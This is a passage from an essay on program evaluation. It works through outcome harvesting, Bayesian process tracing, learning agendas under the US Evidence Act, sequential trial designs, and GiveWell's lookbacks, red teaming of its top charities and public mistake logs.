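Whether a harvest changes the theory depends on how the team uses it. Christian Aid Ireland, whose programs were slow to move from flexible adjustments to real adaptation, used harvests in its strategy testing. According to Pasanen and Barnett, staff rated the significance of each verified change from 1 to 5 before comparing the changes with the theory of change. This order makes it harder to inflate a small change because the theory predicted it, or to ignore a large one because the theory didn't.

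ICFW's *Outcome Harvesting Overview* (2020) gives a more direct example. ICFW, a child and family institute in Milwaukee, found that its harvest challenged the staff's assumptions about which past activities had helped. The staff were judging their own work, and they treated the harvest as monitoring rather than formal evaluation. But they had less reason to report this finding than to report that their assumptions were correct.

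### How much a clue is worth

In process tracing, the evaluator lists the traces each explanation should have left, such as an email or a phrase in a draft, and then looks for them. According to *Process tracing for program evaluation*, political scientists have used the method for decades to choose between explanations of a single case. The evaluator Barbara Befani, writing for EBA (2021), a Swedish committee that studies aid, credits Claire Hutchings at Oxfam with what may have been its first use in development evaluation.

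Process tracers sort tests of evidence into four types, according to whether a claim must pass the test to be true and whether passing is enough to establish it. Real evidence is seldom so clear-cut, so it helps to replace these yes-or-no conditions with probabilities. This table shows how each test would change our confidence that the charity's figures helped persuade the ministry, starting from 50%. The probabilities are invented.

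| Test | Clue | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if false | Confidence if found | Confidence if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Officials came to the charity's conference | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | Officials had the figures before they drafted the policy | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | A ministry draft repeats a misprint from the charity's report | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
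| Doubly decisive | The complete file on the decision gives the figures as a reason | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule. For the smoking gun, confidence after finding the misprint is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. The chances of not finding it are 70% and 95%, so confidence after not finding it is 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%.

A hoop test is mainly useful for ruling a claim out. Officials can't have been persuaded by figures they had never seen, so failing the test almost eliminates the claim. Passing it proves little, because officials ignore many of the reports they receive. A smoking gun is mainly useful for confirming a claim. The misprint is hard to explain except by copying, but its absence is only weak evidence against the claim, because an official who used the figures could easily have corrected it.

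A common mistake is to count the same clue twice. If the charity passes the hoop test and also finds the smoking gun, it might multiply the two likelihood ratios, 1.9 and 6, and arrive at 92% confidence. But officials could not have copied the misprint without having the report, so once we know about the misprint, passing the hoop test adds nothing and confidence should stay at 86%.

The evaluator also has to ask whether she would have seen a clue if it existed. Suppose the ministry has lost half its emails, so even if officials had the figures, she has only a 50% chance of finding proof. Failing to find it would then lower her confidence from 50% to about 41%, rather than to 9%. An evaluator who forgets this will underrate programs that work with secretive governments.

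### Gorilla permits in Uganda

Pasanen and Barnett describe an evaluation that used process tracing with Bayes' rule. A Ugandan conservation network wanted to know whether it had influenced the national wildlife authority's decision to give local communities a larger share of the fee tourists pay to see gorillas. The evaluators stated two simple hypotheses about the network's influence and broke the contribution claims into steps. They then searched interviews, minutes and emails for traces of each step and assessed how strongly each trace counted for or against it.

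The evaluation helped rule out two rival explanations. It also showed that pressure from the communities had mattered in a way the evaluators had not fully understood at the start. The explanation of the network's results therefore changed from persuasion by the network to pressure on the authority from both the network and the communities. Pasanen and Barnett don't report whether the network then changed its plans, though it might reasonably have spent more time helping communities make their own case.

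They also describe a midterm evaluation of Chukua Hatua, Oxfam's program to strengthen civil society in Tanzania, that combined process tracing with an outcome harvest. The evaluators tested three outcomes and found that two had happened fully and one partly. They concluded that none would have happened without the program, though other causes had also contributed. They also found two negative outcomes. Instead of making recommendations, they gave the staff points to discuss while planning the program's final years. This left the decision with the people who could change the plan, but made it easier for them to do nothing.

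### Witnesses with something to gain

The people who ran a campaign usually know the most about it. Wilson-Grau and Britt call them the best informants and acknowledge that they have an interest in the answer. The outside witnesses are meant to correct for this, but staff may recommend them, and the sample form offers witnesses only three answers (fully agree, partly agree or disagree), with room for comments.

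A friendly witness's agreement can add almost as little evidence as the head teacher's letter of praise. Suppose we are 50% confident in the charity's story, and an ally of the charity would confirm it with 90% probability if it were true and 70% if it were false. The ally's agreement raises our confidence to only 56%. A ministry official who would prefer to credit the minister might confirm the story with 50% probability if it were true and 5% if it were false, so her agreement would raise our confidence from 50% to 91%. The charity should therefore look for witnesses who would rather disagree, and someone else should choose them.

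*Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (Mayne, 2019) argues that stakeholders' opinions about a program's contribution are not central to a contribution claim. This seems right, because the official can say which document she had on her desk when she wrote the proposal, and an evaluator may be able to check that, but she is less reliable about how much it influenced her.

### Harvests of success

Wilson-Grau and Britt acknowledge that people are less likely to remember, record and report negative outcomes. They have harvesters warn informants that a list of only successes suggests either that the claims aren't credible or that the organization isn't taking enough risks. This is a clever way to make admitting failure respectable, but it might also lead informants to add one or two harmless failures for show.

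Even an honest harvest leaves out the attempts that changed nothing, as does USAID's competition for the best examples of CLA. If the charity lobbied 20 city councils and three of them began paying for glasses, a harvest could produce three well-verified outcomes and no record of the other 17 councils. The 653 outcomes from the UN trust fund also can't show how often its grantees' work succeeded. The harvest at Oxfam Novib covered 38 grantees but produced outcomes from only 30, and it would be useful to know why the other eight had none.

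The charity can fix much of this by listing everything it tries and having the harvester follow up a random sample from the list. The harvester should also choose at random which outcomes to verify, because staff would naturally offer the ones with the best paperwork.

Thorough outcome harvesting is expensive. Changing the Way We Care (2025), a program that helps children live in families instead of orphanages, published guidance based on its own experience with the method. The acknowledgments list two outside consultants who helped with the initial training and design, and 13 monitoring staff at Catholic Relief Services who worked on the harvests. A small charity could hardly match this scale, and might do better to verify five outcomes properly than to collect fifty without checking them.

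### Where the probabilities come from

Nobody has data on how often ministries repeat misprints from reports they didn't use, so the evaluator who puts the chance at 5% is guessing. If the true figure is 15%, finding the misprint raises confidence in the charity's claim to 67% instead of 86%. If it is 1%, confidence rises to 97%. The result also depends on initial confidence. With the original figures, someone who began 20% confident in the claim would be only 60% confident after finding the misprint.

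The numbers are still useful, because an evaluator who calls the evidence "strong" is making the same guesses without showing them. Once she writes down 5%, an opponent can argue for 15%, and both can see how much it changes the answer. She could also report a range, here 67% to 97%, which would be more honest than 86% and would still support the claim. Befani recalls working on verbal labels for confidence that correspond to ranges of probability, which suit people who don't want to claim more precision than they have.

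Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce called their version of process tracing with Bayes' rule "contribution tracing" and applied it to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* lists less confirmation bias among the method's benefits. That is plausible if the evaluator sets the probabilities before she sees the evidence. If she sets them afterwards, she can easily persuade herself that the evidence she found was a smoking gun and that any missing evidence was only a straw in the wind.

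Even well-estimated probabilities of contribution don't show how large a program's effect was. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, say they aim to raise confidence that a program had an impact rather than to measure it. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* likewise warns that the method can't estimate a program's net effect. Even if there is a 95% chance that the charity contributed something, it may have contributed very little.

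### Rivals that nobody pursues

Contribution is an easy standard to meet. Patton, quoted in a commentary on Mayne's *Making causal claims*, worries that it is so weak that "a finding of no contribution is extremely unlikely". If the charity sent a report and the ministry later acted, someone will be able to argue that the report contributed. The main protection against this is to investigate rival explanations seriously.

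Outcome harvesting requires little of that work. A basic outcome description covers the change and the program's part in it, and describing other people's contributions is optional. One of Wilson-Grau and Britt's examples is a Palestinian employment fund that the Palestinian Authority revived in 2009. The description credits a coalition that had publicized research on unemployment, mobilized 1.2 million people and helped find money for the fund. This may all be true, but it doesn't show whether the Authority had its own reasons for reviving the fund, or whether donors had already offered to pay.

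Contribution analysis requires more, though Mayne's position seems to have shifted. In 2011 he required evaluators to account for other influences and disprove alternative explanations. By 2019 he argued that external causes play only a limited role in arriving at a contribution claim. This is partly reasonable, because the charity's figures may have been necessary even if the opticians also helped persuade the ministry. But if the opticians had persuaded the ministry before the figures arrived, the charity's claim is false. An evaluator can't tell which happened without investigating the opticians' role.

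In 2012, Lemire, Nielsen and a colleague proposed the Relevant Explanation Finder, a tool that helps an evaluator work systematically through the other influences and rival explanations. Two later evaluations of health projects found it useful, and one of them recommended simpler criteria. It would be cheaper to give an independent evaluator a week to write the strongest case that the opticians caused the outcome.

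### A theory that always fits in the end

Practice now varies so much that it is hard to say what a good contribution analysis looks like. Nielsen and Lemire call for quality standards, and the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* aims to clarify what the method involves and how to judge it.

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group explains that evaluators using contribution analysis refine the initial theory rather than test it as a hypothesis. They move back and forth between the theory, the evidence and alternative explanations until the theory becomes an "explanation of change". In process tracing, by contrast, the group has evaluators list the traces they expect, look for them, and then revise the theory if necessary.

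Refining a theory as evidence comes in is a sensible way to find a good explanation. The charity would never have guessed that its cost estimate mattered if the evaluator had only checked the original theory. But a theory adjusted to fit the evidence will fit it whether or not the theory is true, so the same evidence can't also confirm it. The name of the sixth step in Mayne's procedure adds to the risk of mistaking fit for confirmation, because it implies that the contribution story will end up stronger. An evaluator should be equally ready to conclude that the evidence doesn't support a contribution story at all.

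To pass the six tests of a disciplined revision, the charity should therefore keep the original theory alongside the new one and use the new one to predict something it hasn't yet seen. If officials care most about cost, then in the charity's next campaign, for free school breakfasts, its costings should appear in the ministry's drafts and its research on pupils' concentration should not. If the drafts quote the research but not the costings, the explanation that fitted the eye tests was probably wrong, or at least true only of that one decision.

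## Learning questions and decision points fixed in advance

The tutoring charity has predicted what will appear in the ministry's drafts on free school breakfasts, but it hasn't decided what to do if the prediction is wrong, so it might run its next campaign the same way regardless. A learning question is a question that a team writes down in advance because the answer should inform a particular decision. A decision point is a date or threshold, also fixed in advance, at which the team has to decide whether to continue, change or stop.

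### Tying a question to a decision

A learning question needs evidence that could answer it, a threshold, a date and a person who will decide. Suppose the charity is tutoring in 50 schools picked by lottery while another 50 wait, and a funder is considering whether to pay for the rest. This table shows a question that would help the funder and one that wouldn't:

| | Useful | Useless |
|---|---|---|
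| Question | How much more progress in reading do pupils make in the schools with tutoring? | What are we learning about how tutoring supports young readers? |
| Evidence | Reading tests in all 100 schools in July, run by an outside evaluator | Staff reflections, case studies and other sources |
| Threshold | Three months' extra progress or more: pay for the other 50 schools. Less than one month: stop. In between: run it for one more year, then decide. | None |
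| Date | September 15 | Ongoing |
| Who decides | The funder's head of education | The partnership |

The threshold is three months because tutoring costs $2,400 a pupil, and if the funder could buy a month's progress from another reading program for $800, tutoring has to add three months to be worth the money. Without a threshold, the charity would probably find a gain of one month promising and a skeptic would call it a failure. The middle band is there because reading tests aren't precise enough to separate a gain of 2.9 months from one of 3.1. The funder allows only one extra year so that the program can't stay in the band forever.

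A learning question is useless if no answer to it could be disappointing. Asking what a charity will learn is one example, since the charity is bound to learn something. A funder can test a question by considering what it would do after the best plausible answer and after the worst. If it would do the same thing in both cases, it can save the cost of the study.

### A law that requires learning agendas

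The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, which became law in January 2019, requires each of 24 major American federal agencies to appoint an evaluation officer and publish a learning agenda, a list of policy questions it intends to answer. According to *Learning Agenda*, a page by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the list must be accompanied by the data and methods the agency may use and the obstacles it expects.

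The first agendas covered fiscal years 2022 to 2026, and agencies published separate evaluation plans every year. *Section 290—Evaluation and Evidence-Building Activities* (2025), guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), merged the two into an annual evidence plan, starting with fiscal year 2027. Each agency now picks three to five priority questions, which OMB must approve. The agency must finish each piece of work within 12 months and explain how it will use the evidence in decisions.

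That covers most of what the funder's question included, but the guidance doesn't require a threshold or the name of the decision-maker. The 12-month limit should stop studies from arriving after the decision. It also favors questions that can be answered quickly, although an agency may answer a larger question in parts. Each question must also serve a priority of the administration or the head of the agency. An agency could still ask whether a favorite policy works, but it would need permission from the president's own budget office.

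The US Department of Agriculture's *Evidence Plan* for 2027 contains both good and bad questions. One study will examine pilot projects that simplify farm loan applications. Officials will use its findings on processing times, customer satisfaction and repayment to decide which changes to make permanent and whether to expand the pilots. This is close to a proper decision point, but the plan has no threshold. If loans go through ten days faster and defaults rise slightly, officials can decide either way and cite the study. Repayment also depends on harvests and prices, so comparing repayment before and after the change may mislead them.

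Another of the department's questions is "How have RD investments improved the economic well-being of rural communities?" (RD is its rural development arm). The wording presupposes an improvement. The study behind it is better than the question, because it will also examine why some investments produced little or nothing.

It is hard to say how much the Act has changed decisions. The Data Foundation (2025), a non-profit that promotes the use of data in government, cites a November 2024 survey in which 83% of federal evaluation officials said the Act was helping their agencies achieve their missions, though these officials have a professional interest in its success. By then 95% of large agencies had published learning agendas. Published agendas are outputs, however, and don't show whether the Act achieved the outcome that matters, which is changing decisions.

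Other observers are less impressed. The Federation of American Scientists supports learning agendas, but its *If We've Learned Anything It is that Learning Agendas Bring Evidence* calls them mostly a compliance exercise so far and notes that they had no dedicated funding. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Can Government Learn* finds that agencies measure far more than a generation ago, but that the evidence doesn't consistently inform what Congress funds. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2024) thought it would take several planning cycles to tell whether the Act was working.

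The government then lost many of the people who would run those cycles. In April 2025 the Data Foundation (2025) counted at least 17 vacancies in key posts under the Act. It reported that by June agencies had begun to fill some of these posts, and some agencies were issuing evaluation plans for 2026. But the Data Foundation's *2025-in-Review* (2025) describes the changes to the government's capacity for this work as "increasing and compounding". The Department of Agriculture's plan lists the loss of staff who know how to do rigorous evaluations as one of the department's challenges.

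Agencies were supposed to publish their first combined plans in February 2026. The Small Business Administration's *Annual Evidence Plan* is dated April 3, and EPA's *Environmental Protection Agency Draft Fiscal Year 2027 Evidence Plan* (2026) was still a draft at the end of April. So the legal requirement has survived, and the new plans, as written, are tied more closely to decisions than the old agendas were. The planned work doesn't start until October 2026, so it is too early to know whether officials will act on the answers.

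### Why repeated looks mislead

There is also a statistical reason to fix decision points in advance. Researchers commonly call a result significant if a program with no effect would produce one at least that large only 5% of the time. That 5% applies only if they test once. Suppose the charity plans to study 1,000 pupils, half of them tutored, but tests the results after every 200 and stops as soon as they are significant. If tutoring does nothing, the charity has up to five chances to get a significant result by luck, so its risk of a false positive is higher than 5%.

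If the five looks were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The looks aren't independent, because each includes all the earlier pupils, so unremarkable results at 800 pupils are likely to stay unremarkable at 1,000. The true figure is about 14%, nearly three times what the charity would report. In half of these cases, tutoring would appear to do harm. With two looks the figure is about 8%, and with ten about 19%.

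Medical statisticians faced this problem because they couldn't ethically wait for the end of a trial if patients were dying on one of the treatments. Their solution was the group-sequential design. The researchers decide beforehand how many times they will look, and set a stricter standard at each look so that the chance of a false positive over the whole trial stays at 5%. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same standard every time in 1977. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts out very strict and relaxes. For five looks, the result has to be significant at these levels:

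| Look | Pupils so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 400 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 600 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 800 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Overall chance of a false positive | | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's version makes it easier to stop early, but the charity would have to plan for about 23% more pupils to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. O'Brien and Fleming's version needs only about 3% more, because it saves nearly all of the 5% for the final analysis. This version suits a charity that would stop early only for a very strong result.

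Stopping early because a program seems to be failing can't produce a false success, but it raises the chance of giving up on a program that works, so researchers usually set a separate threshold for it.

Most programs don't run significance tests at their reviews, but they have the same problem. A team that checks its figures every few months and writes to its donors whenever they look good will eventually have good results to report, even if the program doesn't work.

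### Pre-analysis plans

Researchers can also fool themselves when they look at the data only once, if they choose what to analyze after seeing the results. To prevent this, they write a pre-analysis plan beforehand, listing the outcomes, the groups they will compare and the statistical tests. They normally put it in a public registry, which records the date. The No Lean Season researchers had such a plan.

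In 2012, the economists Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel showed how a plan fixed in advance can stop researchers from picking the outcomes that suit a conclusion. They had run a randomized trial of an aid program in Sierra Leone that gave villages money and tried to make their politics more inclusive. Their plan committed them to a long list of outcomes. Overall, those outcomes showed that the program had brought public goods such as schools and latrines but hadn't changed how villages made decisions. They also showed that by picking outcomes from the same data, they could have reported that the program strengthened local institutions, or that it weakened them.

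Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two did. Existing care had also improved by then, which made it harder for new drugs to show a benefit, but such a large drop suggests that some of the earlier successes depended on researchers being free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

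### Signposts where no trial is possible

The charity can't run a trial on whether the ministry will keep paying for eye tests. The nearest equivalent to a pre-analysis plan comes from assumption-based planning, a method that James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when many of the army's assumptions were about to fail. It has five steps:

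1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that are load-bearing, meaning that the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning that they could plausibly fail while the plan is running. The charity's plan relies on the ministry to pay for eye tests, and a new minister could end that.
3. For each of these, choose signposts, events that would show the assumption is starting to fail. The charity might choose a draft budget in March with no money for eye tests.
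4. Plan shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, such as briefing the finance ministry in January.
5. Plan hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as an agreement with local opticians to test pupils at cost.

A signpost works as a decision point if someone is assigned to watch for it and knows what to do when it appears. Signposts are weaker evidence than a trial: the charity could learn from the draft budget that its funding is at risk, but not whether eye tests help pupils read. A team can also set signposts only for assumptions it has noticed. Still, signposts would have improved strategy testing, in which the team recorded many outside events on timelines without having said in advance which ones would count against the plan.

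### GiveWell's decision on New Incentives

GiveWell, the charity evaluator that had recommended No Lean Season, has applied several of these ideas to its own grants. New Incentives pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to bring their babies in for routine vaccinations. In 2020, when New Incentives was nearing the end of a randomized trial and running short of money, GiveWell (2020) gave it $253,054 a month for up to seven and a half months. That covered the rest of the trial, time for GiveWell to study the results, and an extra month for New Incentives to plan how to close if GiveWell decided against further funding.

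The trial found that the payments raised vaccination rates by 22 percentage points, from 36%. GiveWell made New Incentives a top charity and recommended a further $16.8 million in November 2020. GiveWell could easily have refused, and the extra month meant that staff and families would then have had some warning.

GiveWell set another decision point in May 2023, when it offered New Incentives money to expand into 47 more districts, provided surveys showed that the districts would meet GiveWell's cost-effectiveness bar. Two states, Adamawa and Taraba, fell below the bar, and as of October 2024 New Incentives had not expanded there.

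### Comparing the forecast with the result

In 2025 GiveWell began publishing lookbacks, which compare what it expected from a grant with what it now thinks happened. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) explains that it usually does them two to three years after the grant. The lookback on New Incentives, by GiveWell (2025), covers the $16.8 million:

| | Expected in 2020 | Estimated in 2025 |
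|---|---|---|
| Children enrolled | 440,000 | 910,000 |
| Cost per child enrolled | $38 | $18 |
| Share who would have been vaccinated anyway | 67% | 76% |
| Deaths averted | 4,300 | 7,900 |
| Cost-effectiveness, as a multiple of GiveWell's benchmark | 11 | 25 |

The program was about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had expected, mainly because it cost half as much per child. GiveWell attributes the lower cost to economies of scale, New Incentives' efforts to save money, and the fall of the Nigerian currency, but hasn't worked out how much each contributed. The breakdown matters because GiveWell could expect economies of scale in other programs but can't count on a currency falling.

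Only some of the figures in the right-hand column are observations. New Incentives counted the children and the money, but the deaths averted are estimates from a newer version of GiveWell's model. That model assumes vaccines prevent 0.75 deaths indirectly for every death they prevent directly, up from 0.5 in the old version, and GiveWell is highly uncertain about this. The program's estimated effect on vaccination still comes from the original trial. The lookback is therefore a good test of GiveWell's cost forecast but a much weaker test of whether the program saved as many lives as hoped.

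GiveWell also checked 21 forecasts to which it had attached probabilities, and judged eight of them accurate. That count ignores the probabilities, even though an event that GiveWell thought 55% likely should fail to happen almost half the time. The Brier score takes them into account. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. GiveWell's 21 forecasts score about 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% to every question.

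This is less damning than it sounds because many of the forecasts overlap, and one of the worst, made at 85%, failed because GiveWell made a decision in April instead of March. The choice of questions is a bigger problem. GiveWell made all 21 forecasts between January 2022 and January 2024, after the grant, and several were about the size or timing of its own next grant. GiveWell itself points out that none was about how many children New Incentives would enroll. Its 2020 model included figures for enrollment and cost but no ranges, so we can't tell how surprised GiveWell should have been by a cost as low as $18.

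### The error in the lookback

GiveWell published the lookback on July 9, 2025, and found mistakes in it on July 21. The first version covered all $120 million GiveWell had directed to New Incentives and estimated that this money had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths. But GiveWell had calculated the cost of averting a death from the costs it expected when it made the grants, instead of the lower costs it later observed. The corrected estimate was about 45,000 deaths. GiveWell also decided that the total was misleading because some of the money was still unspent, so it rewrote the lookback to focus on the first $16.8 million.

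An outside critic had prompted GiveWell to recheck its figures, although the criticism was unrelated to the errors GiveWell found. GiveWell's staff also noticed that New Incentives had announced its five millionth infant, while their own estimate implied six million through 2026. The revised lookback explains all this, and GiveWell kept the July 2025 version online. That satisfies the fifth test of a disciplined revision and let outsiders see that the correction made GiveWell's grant look better. Corrections in that direction warrant a little more caution, but here the reason is clear enough to check.

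### Lookbacks with bad news

GiveWell's other early lookback was less favorable. GiveWell had expected the money spent in the first two years of Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A program in new Nigerian states to avert 2,200 deaths, and it now estimates 450. Vitamin A deficiency seems to be rarer there than GiveWell had thought, and more children would have received supplements without the program.

A grant of about $65 million to Evidence Action, the organization behind No Lean Season, shows why a forecast of outputs isn't enough. From 2022 the money paid for chlorine dispensers next to water sources in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell's *Lookback* reports that Evidence Action had installed about 24,000 new dispensers by the end of 2023, as projected. But the dispensers only help people who turn the dial each time they fetch water, and the number who did was only about a third of GiveWell's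 estimate.

The program's routine monitoring had missed this. In March 2024 a separate study in Kenya found much lower use in some of the same villages, so GiveWell paid for independent surveys. In *Looking Back to Give Better*, a June 2026 webinar, GiveWell's staff (2026) blamed most of the discrepancy on data collectors who hadn't followed the written procedure, such as when choosing households or reading the chlorine tests. Small errors of this kind multiply, so three that each inflate a figure by 44% will together triple it.

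GiveWell did not renew the grant. In *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard*, Evidence Action announced that over 24 months it would end the program in Malawi and cut its reach in Uganda to 55% of the existing level. This is the clearest case in which checking a forecast changed what both the funder and the charity did, though the warning came from a study that overlapped with the program by chance. Funders can't rely on such an overlap, so they should pay for an independent measurement of the outcome when they make a grant.

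GiveWell has since made its lookbacks more demanding. For a 2023 grant to distribute malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, its researchers compared children born just before and just after the nets reached their province. This checked the outcome much more directly than the New Incentives lookback did. The researchers found that the nets cut child deaths by about 25%, close to the forecast.

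Lookbacks can't show what happened to the grants GiveWell turned down. Alex Cohen, one of GiveWell's program directors, said at the webinar that New Incentives was close to the funding bar when GiveWell first considered it, and that refusing it would have been a mistake. If an estimate can be off by a factor of two, GiveWell has probably rejected some programs as good as New Incentives, and it will never do a lookback on them. It could learn something about these errors by funding a few programs just below the bar, chosen by lottery, and doing lookbacks on those too.

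### When the question goes out of date

Fixed questions can miss what matters when circumstances change. GiveWell gave $13 million to Results for Development, which helped Tanzania's government supply health facilities with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. According to GiveWell's recap of a webinar, the share of facilities that stocked it rose from about 48% to 90%. Other medicines became more available more slowly, so the grant probably helped. But when Adam Salisbury of GiveWell visited Tanzania, officials told him that one of the main benefits had been help forecasting demand for bed nets and HIV drugs, which GiveWell had never expected. The government's leadership had also changed during the grant. He concluded that funders shouldn't "overanchor" to specific, linear theories of change, and should give more weight to factors like the grantee's relationship with the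 government.

He is right that a funder can't predict each decision a government will make. But GiveWell was clear from the start about its main objective, the supply of amoxicillin, and without that it would have had little to compare with other medicines. It found the unexpected benefit because someone asked. A funder can fix a few questions in advance for the decision and use an open conversation for everything else. It can also test Salisbury's advice by rating each grantee's relationship with the government before the grant and later checking whether the well-connected grantees did better.

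A team can also change its plan if it records the change. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed that researchers running a group-sequential trial can add or move interim looks at the data, as long as they stay within the same total allowance for false positives and don't choose the dates based on the results. For other plans, too, it matters what the team knew when it made the change. If a flood closes the schools in June and the charity moves its reading tests to October before anyone has seen a score, the tests are as good as before. But if it moves them because pupils did badly in a practice test, the funder should be suspicious. The record should therefore include the date, the reason and what the team had already seen.

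Suppose the July tests show that tutoring adds less than a month of progress, but head teachers report that tutored pupils now miss fewer days of school. That finding may be important, and it would be foolish to ignore it just because it wasn't in the plan, but the charity would be choosing attendance as a measure after hearing that it had improved. The funder should stop paying for tutoring as a reading program, as it said it would. If it is interested in the attendance figures, it can pay for a new trial in some of the schools still waiting, with an attendance threshold that both sides agree on before tutoring begins.

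## Public mistake logs and failure reports

If the July tests show that tutoring adds less than a month of progress, the charity's funder will know, but someone planning the same program in another city may not. Some organizations publish their failures, partly so that others can learn from them. A mistake log is a public, dated list of an organization's errors and the changes it made in response. A failure report, usually annual, collects accounts by staff and volunteers of what went wrong in their own work. A closure notice explains why an organization ended a program, as Evidence Action's did for No Lean Season.

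### Engineers Without Borders Canada

In January 2008, Nick Jimenez was training to work in Ghana for Engineers Without Borders Canada (EWB), a development charity. He asked one of its founders how EWB could claim to value humility when it often bragged and rarely mentioned its mistakes in public. A year later, he and some colleagues wrote up failures from their own work and handed out 100 copies at the annual meeting, surprising the board and the chief executive. Ashley Good, who later led organizational learning at EWB, tells this story in the foreword to EWB's *2017 Failure Report* (2018), the tenth in the series.

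In January 2011, EWB and two partners launched Admitting Failure, a website where people in the aid sector could post their own failures. When announcing the launch, Esper described starting new projects and wondering why nobody had tried them before. Often somebody had tried them, then abandoned both the project and its lessons. McCambridge's *Nonprofits Admitting Failure* quotes the site's founders as arguing that hiding failures condemns aid organizations to repeat them.

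It is unclear whether the Admitting Failure site still collects stories. Good later founded a consultancy, Fail Forward, which credits the site's "successes and failures" as its inspiration, and in 2016 she published a guide to writing failure reports. Engineers Without Borders Canada was still active in 2026, but it may have stopped producing the reports. Its list of news posts doesn't mention any, though it doesn't mention the 2017 report either.

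The tenth report contains eight stories. In one, a student chapter hoped for 400 players at a fundraising chess tournament and got 25. In another, volunteers asked Calgary restaurants to serve fair trade dishes, and one restaurant agreed. The most serious story comes from a volunteer in Nairobi at FarmDrive, a start-up whose phone app connects small farmers with financial services. The app was in English, and farmers sent messages asking how to apply for a loan or whether they could have the texts in Swahili. The surveys meant to improve the app were also in English, so farmers struggled to explain what was wrong with it. None of the stories is about a whole venture failing.

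### What GiveWell lists and leaves out

GiveWell keeps a much fuller record on its mistakes page, which had 43 entries in November 2025, 11 of them under "major issues". It tries to list preventable mistakes that may have affected its decisions and led it to change something, especially any that might make donors reconsider giving to it. It leaves out small research errors and missteps that mainly reduced its productivity or growth. Most entries explain how GiveWell fell short and how it responded, and the page links to older versions.

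These rules exclude some important failures. A reasonable decision that turned out badly isn't a preventable mistake, so No Lean Season has no entry, and readers have to look for such cases in GiveWell's grant pages and lookbacks. GiveWell also focuses on errors that could affect how people see its work, so a "major" issue isn't necessarily one that led to lost lives. One major issue is that in 2020 GiveWell used scrambled versions of donors' email addresses on Facebook to find new donors, without first letting everyone opt out. The "smaller issues" include an assumption that made bed net campaigns look considerably more cost-effective than they were.

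The first entry on the page has taken the longest to fix. Since 2016 GiveWell has kept much of its research on possible programs private because it preferred to spend its time finding new ones. It admitted this in 2018 and planned to make progress in 2020, but didn't post an update until September 2023. In November 2025, GiveWell still hadn't published 22 grant pages more than three months after approving the grants. It now requires researchers to have a first draft of the grant page when they request approval. In eight months of 2025 it published 50 grant pages, more than in all of 2024.

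Another entry led to faster results. GiveWell had been putting raw data into its models without checking whether the numbers made sense. Its figures implied that the rotavirus vaccine prevented almost no deaths from diarrhea in India, although a trial there had found that the vaccine cut severe cases by 54%. GiveWell posted this mistake in April 2024 and began comparing several sources. It concluded that its usual source had badly underestimated malaria in Chad, and directed more than $29 million to malaria programs there. It also found that it had overestimated malaria in the Nigerian state of Anambra, and decided not to renew a $20 million bed net campaign there. This fix probably went faster because it affected grants GiveWell was about to make, whereas publishing old research competed with work on those grants.

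### Red teaming the top charities

GiveWell had found the scale of the data problem by red teaming, or assigning people to criticize its own work. From August to November 2023, about five researchers spent two weeks full-time on each of its four top charities. Most of them had little experience with the program they were criticizing, so they had less reason to defend it. Colleagues who knew the program answered their questions, and one to four outside experts commented on each charity.

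GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) lists four mistakes that GiveWell thought it should already have caught. It had paid too little attention to whether people could get nets or vaccines elsewhere, taken raw data at face value, ignored overlap between programs, and consulted too few outside experts. The report also lists 10 areas that needed more work, most of which GiveWell had known about and put off.

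GiveWell expected to make about $325 million in grants in 2024. It predicted that, because of the exercise, $5 million to $40 million of this would go to grants it wouldn't otherwise have made, and that it would withhold another $5 million to $40 million it would otherwise have granted. GiveWell's follow-up, *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, reports that the actual figures were about $37 million made and $20 million withheld, out of about $340 million. Both figures are within the predicted ranges, but the ranges were wide and GiveWell published them in September 2024, when most of the year was over.

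Better data accounts for about $34 million of the grants made and $14 million of those withheld. These are rough estimates because some decisions would have changed even without red teaming, and GiveWell had to guess how much credit red teaming deserved for each one. The $14 million presumably comes from giving red teaming 70% of the credit for the $20 million decision in Anambra. If red teaming got full credit for that decision, the total withheld would be about $26 million, and if it got none, about $6 million. The figures measure only how much money moved, so they can't be used to estimate how much more good it did.

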